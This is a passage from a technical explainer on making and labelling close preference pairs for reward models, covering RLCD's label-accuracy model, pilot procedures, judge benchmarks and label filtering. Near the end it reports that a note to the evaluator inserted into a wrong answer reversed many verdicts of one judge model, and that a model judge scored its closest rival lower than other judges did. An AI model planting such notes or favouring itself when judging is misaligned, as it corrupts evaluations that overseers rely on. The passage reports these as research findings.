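Even so, the synthetic pairs improved the reward model. Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and used the trained reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to each test request. A separate, stronger reward model then scored the choices. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best reward model trained on generated text. On summaries of Reddit posts, LENS raised the score from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23 for generated text. Generating the HH-RLHF data took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6.

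Each generated text pair in this comparison consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a sample, so the pairs were easy to tell apart. The results don't show whether LENS would beat text pairs chosen for having similar scores.

Two other experiments are relevant to difficulty. In the first, a moderate amount of noise worked best, scoring 1.96 on HH-RLHF at four times the data. A tenth of that noise variance gave 1.63, and a hundred times that variance gave 1.51. In the second, separating the preferred and rejected responses too strongly during training also lowered the score. Tao and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs had become too easy to teach the reward model much, but they didn't test this directly.

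The main drawback of LENS for close pairs is that nobody can read the synthetic responses. Each one is a list of 4,096 numbers with no corresponding text, so neither a person nor a language model can compare two of them to correct the label or inspect them for shortcuts. Only a model that takes the same embeddings can score them, and the 93.9% figure comes from such a model. A developer could recheck the text of the original pair, but that wouldn't show whether the noise had changed which response was better.

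## How label accuracy falls as the two responses get closer

Softer wording, smaller edits, fractional control strengths and weak steering can bring two responses closer together, but they also make a wrong label more likely. Appendix N of the RLCD paper contains a small statistical model of this trade-off. The model is too simple to predict the results for a particular dataset, but developers can use it to estimate how many labels will be wrong at a given control strength.

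### The model in the RLCD paper

Yang and colleagues assume that a single number can measure a response's quality on the attribute of interest. In their model, the prompt determines the average quality, and individual responses are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A prompt gap of δ = 3 therefore means that the average response to the positive prompt is three standard deviations better than the average response to the negative one.

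The judge's estimate of each response's quality is the true quality plus a random error, and the judge picks the response with the higher estimate. Yang and colleagues assume that the errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, because the same LLaMA model writes and judges the responses. They suspect that a small model's errors are larger, because a judge has to read both responses at once. Apart from the prompts, this setup is essentially the model of paired comparisons that psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927.

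In RLAIF both responses come from the same prompt, so δ is 0, and the judge picks the better response 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues simulated 100 million pairs and kept only those whose quality differed by at most 0.2. The judge was right on only 52.8% of these close pairs, while prompt labels at δ = 3 were right on 57.4% of equally close pairs.

Prompt labels do better here even though they ignore what the responses say. At δ = 3, two responses are close only if the positive prompt produces an unusually poor response, the negative prompt produces an unusually good one, or both. The negative prompt's response is slightly less likely to come out ahead than to fall just short, so the prompt label is right a little more than half the time.

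### Exact formulas

The formulas below do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its assumptions. If two responses vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them, D, is normal with mean δ and standard deviation √2. The prompt label is right when D is positive, so its overall accuracy is

Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

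For a close pair, suppose the size of the true difference is d, so that D is either +d or −d. The odds that the prompt label is right are the ratio of the two normal densities:

exp(−(d − δ)²/4) / exp(−(d + δ)²/4) = exp(δd)

The accuracy of prompt labels at a difference of d is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−δd)).

When two responses differ by d, a judge whose error has a standard deviation of s is right with probability Φ(d/(√2 × s)), regardless of the prompts. Over all pairs from a single prompt, its accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π, which gives the paper's 75% when s = 1.

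| True difference d | Prompt label, δ = 1 | Prompt label, δ = 3 | Judge, s = 1 | Judge, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.638 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.760 | 0.921 |

The paper's cutoff of 0.2 is strict. Pairs that differ by half a standard deviation are still fairly close, and both kinds of label are much more reliable on them. Developers who need only moderately close pairs can therefore expect more accurate labels than the paper's figures suggest.

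The formula for prompt labels also has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with each response's score equal to δ times its quality. So if the assumptions held, a reward model trained on enough prompt-labelled pairs would rank responses correctly even though many labels were wrong. Weak prompts would shrink the differences between scores, so the developer would need more pairs to learn them.

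### Weaker prompts give more close pairs and worse labels

The next table applies the formulas to four prompt gaps. A close pair is one whose two responses differ by at most 0.2. The last column shows the number of correct labels on close pairs minus the number of wrong ones, per 10,000 pairs generated.

| Prompt gap δ | Accuracy on all pairs | Share of close pairs | Accuracy on close pairs | Correct minus wrong labels on close pairs |
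|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11.2% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 8.8% | 0.525 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 4.2% | 0.55 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.2% | 0.574 | 18 |

Reducing the gap from 3 to 1 produces about seven times as many close pairs, but it makes the labels less accurate, both on the close pairs and on all the others.

The last column is a rough guide to how much a reward model can learn from the close pairs. If the model gives both responses the same score, a correct label and a wrong label push it equally in opposite directions, so only the surplus of correct labels has an effect on average. The surplus peaks at about 48 when δ is √2, about 1.4. Under these assumptions, weakening the prompts helps when the gap is well above 1.4 and hurts when it is below.

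Even under the paper's own assumptions, RLAIF supplies more correct information about close pairs than RLCD, although each of its labels on them is less reliable than RLCD's at δ = 3. The judge labels 52.8% of close pairs correctly, and these make up 11.2% of RLAIF's pairs. Prompt labels are correct on 57.4% of close pairs at δ = 3, but these make up only 1.2% of RLCD's pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, the judge therefore produces a surplus of about 63 correct labels over incorrect ones on close pairs, compared with 18 for prompt labels at δ = 3 and 48 at their best.

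### When a judge labels close pairs better

For very small differences, the accuracy of a prompt label exceeds one half by about δd/4, and the accuracy of a judge label exceeds it by about 0.28d/s. Prompt labels are therefore more accurate on the closest pairs only when

δ > 1.13/s

The better the judge, the higher the threshold δ must pass before prompt labels are better. For a judge with s = 1, which is right on 75% of ordinary same-prompt pairs, the threshold is 1.13. If s is 0.5, the judge is right on 85% of ordinary pairs and the threshold is 2.26, where only 3.2% of the generated pairs are close. If s is 0.25, the judge is right on 92% and the threshold is 4.5, where only about 7 pairs in 10,000 are close, so prompt labels are better than this judge only when there are almost no close pairs to label.

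The same reasoning may explain why the 7B results got much worse in one of RLCD's experiments, when Yang and colleagues replaced the prompt labels with judge labels. At δ = 3, prompt labels are right on 98% of all pairs and a judge with s = 1 is right on about 94%. Yang and colleagues offer their model as a possible explanation, though the gap in their actual data was much smaller than 3.

A developer can also keep only the pairs where the two labels agree. When δ = 1, s = 1 and the true difference is 0.5, each label alone is right a little over 60% of the time. The two labels agree on 53% of such pairs, and the shared label is right for 74% of those.

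All of this assumes that the judge's error stays the same size however far apart the responses are. In a test in *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a model judge chose correctly in 55.1% of comparisons between responses one quality level apart, 63.5% at two levels, 64.4% at three and 56.2% at four. If the error were constant, accuracy should have kept rising. However, the figure for four levels comes from only 53 pairs, so the drop may be due to chance.

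### What RLCD's own labels imply

Yang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of RLCD's labels, using a separate reward model trained on human preferences to score the responses. Inverting the formula for overall accuracy gives the prompt gap implied by each measurement. The last column corrects for the reward model's errors, under an assumption explained below.

| Pairs | Measured accuracy | Implied δ | δ if the scorer is right on 75% of ordinary pairs |
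|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.29 |

These gaps are far smaller than the gap of 3 in the paper's example. If they are roughly right, RLCD's full-strength prompts were already producing many close pairs. At δ = 0.91, about 9.2% of pairs differ by at most 0.2, and turning the prompts off would raise that only to 11.2%. Weakening the prompts would then lower label accuracy and add few close pairs.

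The implied gap grew with the size of the generating model, although the prompts stayed the same. Yang and colleagues had predicted something similar, because they expect larger models' responses to vary less in quality, which would make the same difference in average quality larger relative to the spread. They therefore suggest weaker prompts for larger models. But even at 30B the implied gap is below 1.4, so there is no sign in the measurements that the prompts had become too strong.

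The scorer's mistakes probably make the implied gaps too small. Yang and colleagues call the scorer imperfect, partly because its human labellers may have followed instructions that did not match RLCD's prompts. If its errors are unrelated to which prompt produced a response, they pull the measured accuracy towards one half. In the model, a scorer with error s makes the implied gap smaller than the true gap by a factor of √(1 + s²). A scorer that is right on 75% of ordinary pairs has s = 1, so the true gap is √2 times the implied one, as in the last column.

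The paper doesn't report the scorer's accuracy, but the helpfulness results give a lower bound. The scorer's labels matched the RLAIF judge's on 66% of the 30B helpfulness pairs. If the two make independent errors, each must be right at least as often as their labels match, so the scorer was right on at least 66% of ordinary pairs. That puts the true gap for helpfulness at 30B between 0.91 and about 1.9. Only the upper part of that range would justify weaker prompts.

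The scorer could also have made the labels look more accurate than they were. If RLCD's positive prompt produced longer responses and the scorer gave longer responses higher scores, the scorer would tend to agree with the labels even when they were wrong.

The harmlessness gaps are even less certain. If that scorer were right on 60% of ordinary pairs, the 30B gap would be 1.2, but at 55% it would be 2.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in a standard correction for scorer errors, which becomes unstable when the scorer's accuracy is close to chance. The choice of scorer mattered just as much in Wang and colleagues' *PopAlign* label check, where GPT-4's agreement rate implies a gap of 0.98 and PairRM's implies 0.23.

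The same inversion gives a rough estimate of the RLAIF judge's error. On helpfulness, the judge's labels matched the scorer's on 56% of the 7B pairs and 66% of the 30B pairs. With no correction for the scorer, these rates imply s = 5.2 and s = 1.8. The gap that prompt labels have to exceed is then 0.22 at 7B and 0.62 at 30B. RLCD's implied gaps of 0.66 and 0.91 exceed both thresholds, but by much less at 30B. This fits the human ratings, in which RLCD's large lead over RLAIF on helpfulness disappeared at 30B.

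### A pilot to find the right strength

Before generating a full dataset, a developer can measure the prompt gap at several control strengths. Nobody has published such a sweep for preference pairs, so this procedure is a proposal:

1. Choose about five strengths, from barely noticeable to ordinary prompting.
2. At each strength, generate about 200 pairs for a random selection of real requests.
3. Hide the prompts, shuffle the order of the responses, and have careful annotators pick the better response in every pair.
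4. Calculate the share a of pairs in which the annotators' choice matches the prompt label, and convert it with δ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.
5. Plot δ against strength, with its sampling error, and choose a setting.

In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) give advice that applies to steps 3 and 4. Most of their examples concern image quality, but the statistics are the same. They recommend not letting annotators choose a tie, because ties complicate the analysis. They also advise looking into an annotator who disagrees with the rest before discarding that person's answers.

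A sample of 200 is common in this field, and *PopAlign* used it for its label check, but it gives only a rough estimate. The standard error of δ is approximately

√2 × √(a(1 − a)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(a))

where n is the number of pairs and φ is the standard normal density. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin is about ±0.25 when δ is near zero, ±0.27 at δ = 1 and ±0.36 at δ = 2. Near δ = 3 it is about ±0.6, because the annotators almost always agree with the prompt and a handful of exceptions decides the estimate. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the same warning about comparisons with obvious answers. A pilot of this size can distinguish a gap of 0.5 from a gap of 1.5, but not from a gap of 0.7. Halving the margins takes four times as many pairs.

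The pilot cannot directly measure label accuracy on the closest pairs. At δ = 1, only about 18 of the 200 pairs would differ by 0.2 or less, and the developer could not tell which ones from the annotators' choices. Even if it could, showing that 52.5% accuracy differs from chance would take about 1,600 close pairs, or about 18,000 pairs in total. The developer therefore has to estimate accuracy on close pairs from the formula, and the estimate depends on the formula's assumptions.

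A model can label the pilot pairs more cheaply, but then the developer has to correct for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people check a sample to estimate two rates. Applied to prompt labels, q₁ is how often the model confirms a label that is right, and q₀ is how often it rejects a label that is wrong. If the model confirms a share p of all the labels, the corrected accuracy is

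(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the model confirms 70% of the prompt labels, with q₁ = 0.80 and q₀ = 0.65. The corrected accuracy is 0.35/0.45, or about 78%, and the estimate of δ rises from 0.74 to 1.08.

The uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. With the same two rates, a setting whose labels were 55% accurate would appear 60% accurate. Uncorrected results would therefore overstate accuracy in weak settings and understate it in strong ones, hiding part of the decline that the pilot is meant to find.

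The two rates will probably also change with the control strength, because close pairs are harder for the model to judge, so a developer would need a new human-checked sample at each setting. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 human-checked examples, even with unlimited model labels. Having people label 200 pairs directly gives an interval of 12 to 14 points, so at this scale a model saves little human work.

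The best setting therefore depends on whether the labels come from the prompts or from a judge. For prompt labels, the surplus of correct labels on close pairs is near its maximum when δ is between about 1 and 2. If ordinary prompting gives a gap below 1, the developer has no reason to weaken the contrast. For judge labels, the contrast doesn't make the judge more accurate at a given difference between responses, so a developer who only wants close pairs would get the most of them by using no contrast.

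### Testing the assumptions

**Equal spread.** The two prompts in a pair need not produce equally varied responses, because only the spread of the difference enters the formulas. But if that spread changes with the control strength, a gap of 1 means something different at each setting, because gaps are measured in units of the spread. Strong steering made responses more alike in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues found almost no such change in wording. In samples of 10,000 words from the 7B harmlessness pairs, 21.5% of the words were distinct for RLCD and 21.3% for RLAIF. These percentages don't measure how much the responses varied in quality.

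A developer can test whether the spread is constant by comparing responses at three settings. Suppose responses at strength 0.6 beat those at 0.2 in 64% of pairs, and responses at 1.0 beat those at 0.6 in 64%. If the spread is constant, the two gaps add up, and responses at 1.0 should beat those at 0.2 in about 76% of pairs. With 200 pairs per comparison, the test detects only discrepancies of about 10 percentage points or more.

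Label accuracy also depends on the shape of the distribution. Yang and colleagues write that the exact distribution is not critical as long as it has a single peak, but responses to harmful requests may well have two, because a model tends either to refuse or to comply. Suppose it refuses 80% of the time with the positive prompt and 40% with the negative one. In 48% of pairs only the positive prompt's response is a refusal, and in 8% only the negative prompt's is. In the remaining 44%, both responses refuse or both comply, and labelling them by prompt may be no more accurate than chance. If so, overall accuracy is 70%, but accuracy on these close pairs is only 50%.

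Something similar happens if the prompts affect only some requests. If δ is 0 for half the requests and 2 for the other half, overall accuracy is 71%, but about 73% of the close pairs come from the requests where the prompts made no difference. The pilot results are therefore worth calculating separately for different kinds of request.

RLAIF's harmlessness labels matched the scorer's on only 44% of pairs at 7B and 46% at 30B. Random error cannot push agreement below 50%, so the judge and the scorer must have been measuring different things. RLCD's harmlessness prompts also mixed attributes. One pair contrasted a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" with an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", and a response can easily be inoffensive without being helpful.

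Limiting the prompts to harmlessness does not fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tried this with a 7B model, using descriptions such as "harmless response" and "harmful response". The final model's responses were often irrelevant to the conversation, although GPT-4 judged them more harmless than the RLAIF model's in 80.3% of comparisons.

If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they are usually weighing different aspects in different comparisons, according to Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk. A developer can check for these circular preferences by having annotators compare, in pairs, three responses to the same request, each generated at a different strength.

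Liu and colleagues' score R compares how likely each response is under the two prompts. If the prompts changed only the average quality, R would equal δ × D, and its sign would always identify the better response. In practice, the sign disagreed with human labels on about a fifth of Llama 2 7B's own pairs, so the prompts evidently changed other things as well. Those other things influence R more when the responses are closer in quality.

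### Reducing the spread instead of the contrast

In the model, the two responses vary independently. A developer can change this by editing one response to produce the other, or perhaps by giving both the same opening. The responses then tend to be good or bad together. If their qualities have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of D falls from √2 to √(2(1 − ρ)), and the accuracy of a prompt label at a difference of d becomes

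1/(1 + exp(−δd/(1 − ρ)))

These figures also follow from the paper's assumptions, with a correlation between the two responses added. With a small prompt gap of 0.5 and independent responses, 10.6% of pairs differ by at most 0.2, and the prompt label is right on 51% of those pairs. With a correlation of 0.9, these figures rise to 19% and 62%, and overall accuracy rises from 64% to 87%. Unlike weaker prompts, correlated responses can therefore give both more close pairs and more accurate labels.

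The benefit depends on the edit reliably making the response better or worse. In one *PopAlign* strategy, a model revised its own answer and Wang and colleagues labelled the revision as better. GPT-4's choices matched 55.5% of those labels and PairRM's matched 50.5%. If GPT-4's choices were correct, the average improvement was only about 0.14 times the standard deviation of the differences. A general request to improve an answer may therefore produce a similar response that isn't reliably better. An instruction to remove a particular useful step should give more reliable labels, and a developer can test this in the same pilot by treating each type of edit as another setting.

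## Labelling close pairs with people and model judges

In the RLCD paper's simplified model, the judge's errors always have the same size. Real judges' errors vary in size, so a developer choosing between prompt labels, judge labels and a combination of the two needs measurements on real pairs.

### Relabelling RLCD's pairs with a judge

Yang and colleagues compared the labels from RLCD's opposed prompts with labels from a model judge. They had LLaMA pick the better response in each of the same pairs, using the judging instructions from their RLAIF runs. They then trained a language model on each set of labels and had GPT-4 compare the outputs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on prompt labels.

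| Task | 7B data | 30B data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness requests | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, prompt labels won easily on every task. At 30B, they kept a small lead on harmlessness, roughly tied on helpfulness and clearly lost on outlines. The outline result may partly reflect how GPT-4 judges outlines, since its judgments often differed from those of human raters in the main experiments, and Yang and colleagues used no human raters for this comparison.

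They conclude that the larger model was better at labelling examples close to the boundary. That is plausible, but they didn't separately measure label accuracy on close and distant pairs. A judge that had improved equally on all pairs would have produced the same results.

The figures also resemble GPT-4's verdicts on RLCD against ordinary RLAIF at both sizes. When LLaMA labelled the responses, it seems to have mattered little whether they came from opposed prompts or the same prompt. This could be because RLCD's opposed prompts differed only slightly, so the responses may not have been different enough to make judging much easier.

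### Current judges on hard pairs

LLaMA-30B is a weak judge by current standards. Newer benchmarks test judges on deliberately hard pairs, but they define difficulty differently.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of their 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so writing style does little to help a judge tell them apart. Tan and colleagues expected that a model that can't reliably answer a question would also have trouble recognising the correct answer. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and, as a judge, chose the correct answer in 56.6% of the pairs.

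RM-Bench makes style misleading in the pairs it calls "hard", where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the wrong answers to RM-Bench's chat questions are GPT-4o answers with factual errors inserted. For code and mathematics, automatic checks determine which answers are correct. *RewardBench 2* instead adds more wrong answers. In most of its domains, the judge must find one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

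The table gives recent accuracy on all three benchmarks. The first five rows come from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which used samples of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The last row, for a conventional reward model, comes from *Skill-RM* (2026).

| Judge or reward model | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Not tested | 88.5% |
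| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | Not tested | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 92.8% | 84.1% |

DReX-Max is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option without writing text. This makes it cheaper to run than a judge that reasons first, but reasoning helps a lot when one answer contains a mistake. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score on JudgeBench by almost 9 points and the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score from 65.6% to 84.0%.

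Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from a more lenient scoring rule. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, while Subramanian averaged the results from the two orders. The newer models may also have seen some of these public questions during training.

Even so, a good current judge is far better at finding mistakes than LLaMA-30B was. That doesn't necessarily make it as good at judging close pairs. A JudgeBench pair is hard because the mistake is difficult to find, but the two answers differ greatly in quality. If two answers to the wine-stain question are both correct and one is slightly clearer, the judge has to compare their clarity instead of finding a mistake.

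Subramanian also tested the judges on ordinary human preferences, using 400 human comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. GPT-5.6 without reasoning had scored 14 points higher than Haiku 5.5 at finding mistakes on JudgeBench, but it wasn't noticeably better at predicting what people would prefer. It matched the human choice in 83.1% of cases, compared with 82.6% for Haiku 5.5. These figures leave out 87 comparisons that people called ties, which presumably included many of the closest pairs.

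RM-Bench shows that accuracy can fall even when the difference in correctness stays the same. Subramanian ran four decision models on the full benchmark. They scored 88% to 93% when the correct answer was more elaborate and 73% to 82% when the wrong answer was. The simplified model leaves out this kind of error, since its judge is equally likely to err in either direction.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the pair. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with pairs of conversations in which one contained a deliberate flaw. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on pairs it had written, but seventh on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh on GPT-5.5's pairs and third on its own.

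The wrong answers in JudgeBench are genuine mistakes, and a model that makes a mistake out of ignorance will probably also miss it as a judge. A model may more easily recognise the kinds of flaw it would plant on purpose. If so, using one model to both write and judge should work better for pairs with planted flaws than for pairs made by weak steering, where many flaws arise by chance.

### How people label close pairs

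People also find close pairs hard. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reported its reward models' accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. On helpfulness, the reward model matched about 80% of annotators' choices when they called one response significantly better, and about 55% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure. The reward model may have caused some of this decline, but the paper notes that annotators also agreed with one another less often on similar responses.

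Low agreement between annotators can make their labels look worse than they are. If two people make independent errors and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Two people who are each right 76% of the time therefore agree on only 64% of pairs. If each is right 64% of the time, they agree on 54%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

*Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (Baum and Lang, 1992) reported that people had difficulty labelling generated boundary examples. A neural network learned to recognise handwritten characters by generating images near its decision boundary for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that didn't look like any real character, so people had no sensible label to give.

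Weakly steered text from a language model is less likely to be meaningless than Baum and Lang's hybrids. Text generated by PREADD at half strength, for example, was almost as fluent as ordinary text. An annotator can usually understand both responses but may be unable to rank them. The hybrids are more like strongly steered text that has become incoherent.

When annotators split evenly on a readable pair, it may be unclear which answer is better, or the annotators may want different things. Suppose two wine-stain answers are identical except that one recommends cold water and the other cool water. The same annotator might choose one today and the other next week. But if one answer recommends a harsh product that works in minutes and the other a gentle method that takes all night, some annotators will consistently choose the fast product and others the gentle method.

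A single round of votes can look the same whether a pair is unclear or annotators have different preferences. A developer can tell these cases apart by showing some pairs to the same annotators again after a few weeks, with the order of the responses reversed. If people contradict their own earlier choices, the pair is unclear. If they repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, more votes won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide which preference the reward model should learn.

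More precise labelling instructions can remove some of these disagreements. Tan and colleagues propose ranking responses first by whether they follow the request, then by correctness, and then by style. Under this rule, an annotator should still reject a wrong answer even if they like its confident tone.

Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that on difficult questions, people short of time or expertise may choose the longer or more plausible answer. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when annotators can't check the answers.

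### Combining prompt and judge labels

If one response contains a checkable error, a strong reasoning judge is probably a better source of labels than the prompts that generated the pair. The best judges score above 90% on JudgeBench, while RLCD's prompt labels had a measured accuracy of 54% to 74%. These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. For attributes without a definite right answer, such as harmlessness or tone, a developer can compare both kinds of label with human choices on the pilot pairs.

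A developer can also use both people and model judges, as Yang and colleagues suggested. One way is an agreement filter, which keeps a pair only if the human label and the model label mark the same response as better.

For pairs that differ by at most 0.2, the simplified model makes prompt labels right 57.4% of the time at a prompt gap of 3 and judge labels right 52.8% of the time. If their errors are independent:

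- both are right on 0.574 × 0.528 = 30.3% of pairs
- both are wrong on 0.426 × 0.472 = 20.1% of pairs

The labels agree on 50.4% of pairs, and the shared label is right on 60.1% of those (30.3/50.4). Filtering for agreement therefore discards about half the pairs and improves accuracy by less than 3 percentage points over prompt labels alone.

Out of 1,000 close pairs, the prompt labels are right for 574 and wrong for 426, a surplus of 148 right labels. The filter leaves 303 right labels and 201 wrong ones, a surplus of 102. Among the pairs it discards, the prompt label is still right 54.6% of the time. The filter makes sense when the developer can easily generate replacements, but it wastes information when the supply of pairs is limited.

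Keeping only the pairs whose two labels agree also reduces the share of close pairs in a mixed dataset, because the labels disagree more often on close pairs. At a prompt gap of 3, the two labels would agree on about 92% of pairs that differ by two standard deviations, compared with about half of the closest pairs.

Two existing datasets use filters of this kind. For *RightDiff*, a large Qwen model judged each training pair without seeing its existing label, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the model's judgment matched the label. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, an answer counts as accurate or inaccurate only if two language models independently agree.

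### When both labels share an error

The 60.1% figure assumes that a wrong prompt label doesn't make a wrong judge label more likely. The next table shows what happens if their errors tend to coincide. The first column gives the correlation between the prompt label being right and the judge label being right. Each label's accuracy is the same in every row.

| Correlation | Pairs kept | Accuracy of kept labels |
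|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.1% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the filter keeps more pairs, but their labels are less accurate than unfiltered prompt labels. A developer with no human labels for comparison would see the higher agreement as a good sign. If a filter keeps far more than half of the supposedly close pairs, either the pairs are not very close or the two labels share errors.

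Length is a likely cause if the positive prompt produces longer responses and the judge prefers them. RM-Bench suggests this is a real risk, because every decision model Subramanian tested did worse when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

Another possible cause is that some of RLCD's responses repeated wording from their prompts. A statement in the response that it is ethical, for example, could sway the judge. Subramanian tested a more extreme version by inserting a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer. The note reversed 49.0% of one decision model's correct verdicts and none of DReX-Max's, so the risk depends heavily on the judge.

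Using a different model from the one that wrote the responses as the judge should help, though both models may still prefer longer responses. It also avoids the bias of a model judging its own work. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and one of three judges. It scored Claude Opus 5, its closest rival, 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did.

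A developer can test for shared errors by comparing the prompt label and the judge label with careful human choices on the same sample. If the judge label is wrong much more often when the prompt label is wrong, the errors aren't independent. The developer can repeat the comparison on pairs of equal length to see whether length is responsible.

### When a pair stays uncertain

A developer can keep pairs whose labels conflict by using graded labels, which record how likely one response is to be better. In the calculation with independent errors, the response from the positive prompt would get 0.60 when the judge agrees and 0.55 when it disagrees. Because the judge is less accurate than the prompt label here, its verdict changes the confidence in that label but never reverses it. The developer keeps all 1,000 pairs, provided the training loss can use graded labels.

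But the probabilities must be realistic. Subramanian measured the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy. It was 1.9 percentage points for Jev 1.14, a decision model, and between 3.8 and 8.7 points for the models that generate text. These averages include many pairs with a clear difference, so a judge could still be overconfident on close ones.

When two responses are equally good, labelling them a tie is better than forcing a choice, which would teach the reward model arbitrary preferences. Ties are common between strong models. *K-Bench* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks, and 39.1% of 534 comparisons were ties.

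RewardBench 2 tests for arbitrary preferences with questions that have several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 96.4% on identifying on-topic answers and 94.0% on safety but only 72.9% on this test, so high scores on other tests don't guarantee that a model will give equally correct answers similar scores.

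Annotators in the pilot should still choose a winner. Developers also need to decide in advance how to count ties when they evaluate judges. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, leaving out ties instead of counting them as wrong moved one model from seventh place to second.

Adding judges helps little on the closest pairs. If three independent judges are each right 52.8% of the time, their majority is right 54.2% of the time. It would take about 21 such judges to reach 60%, and about 145 to reach 75%. Asking the same judge again may add nothing, since five decision models that Subramanian tested repeated their verdicts on 96% to 100% of pairs.

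A panel can be affordable for pairs that are only moderately close. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that grading 200 proofs three times with cheap judges cost $0.96 to $2.13, compared with $32.45 for one pass with Claude Opus 4.7. The best cheap judges did about as well as Opus at deciding whether a proof passed, but Opus's scores correlated more strongly with human scores (0.715, compared with 0.62 to 0.68). That difference matters more when both responses are acceptable and one is only slightly better.

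Sending a stronger judge only the pairs that the first judge is unsure about can cut costs. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, Subramanian matched Opus 5.5's 91.7% accuracy by sending it only 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, sending it 60% of the pairs still left the combined accuracy about 2 points below that of Opus alone. The savings would probably be smaller on a dataset of mostly close pairs, because the first judge should be unsure about most of them.

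Giving a judge more information can help more than adding votes. The decision model Kev-4B improved from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench when GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer for it to use. But a reference only helps when there is one right answer. On RewardBench 2, which includes many open-ended requests, references lowered DReX-Max from 87.0% to 81.8%.

The remaining option is to remove doubtful pairs. Tang and colleagues generated 1,200 conversation pairs for *RankJudge*, and automatic checks removed 379 of them. They also dropped pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, then inspected 120 of the rest and found that 17 had wrong or ambiguous labels. These were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the published benchmark leaves out the hardest 5%.

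They also fine-tuned a small judge on equal numbers of pairs from different difficulty levels. When trained on the hardest fifth, it scored less than half as high as when trained on the easiest 60%. Wrong labels may be only part of the reason, since some correctly labelled pairs could have been too difficult for a 4B model to learn from.

Removing the hardest pairs defeats part of the purpose for a developer who wants close ones. Inspecting a sample of them before setting the cutoff would show how many are mislabelled and how many are merely difficult. A pair with a planted flaw is easier to inspect, because the annotator only has to decide whether that flaw is present and makes the response worse.

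## Training the reward model on generated pairs

A developer can train a reward model on generated pairs just as they would on human comparisons, and can adjust the training loss to allow for labels that are sometimes wrong. No such adjustment helps if the labels consistently favour something other than the intended attribute. Prompt labels can have this problem because they favour whatever the better prompt makes more likely.

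### The loss on a close pair

Let Δ be the score of the response marked as better minus the score of the other. The standard loss for one pair, as Lambert gives it, is

−log σ(Δ)

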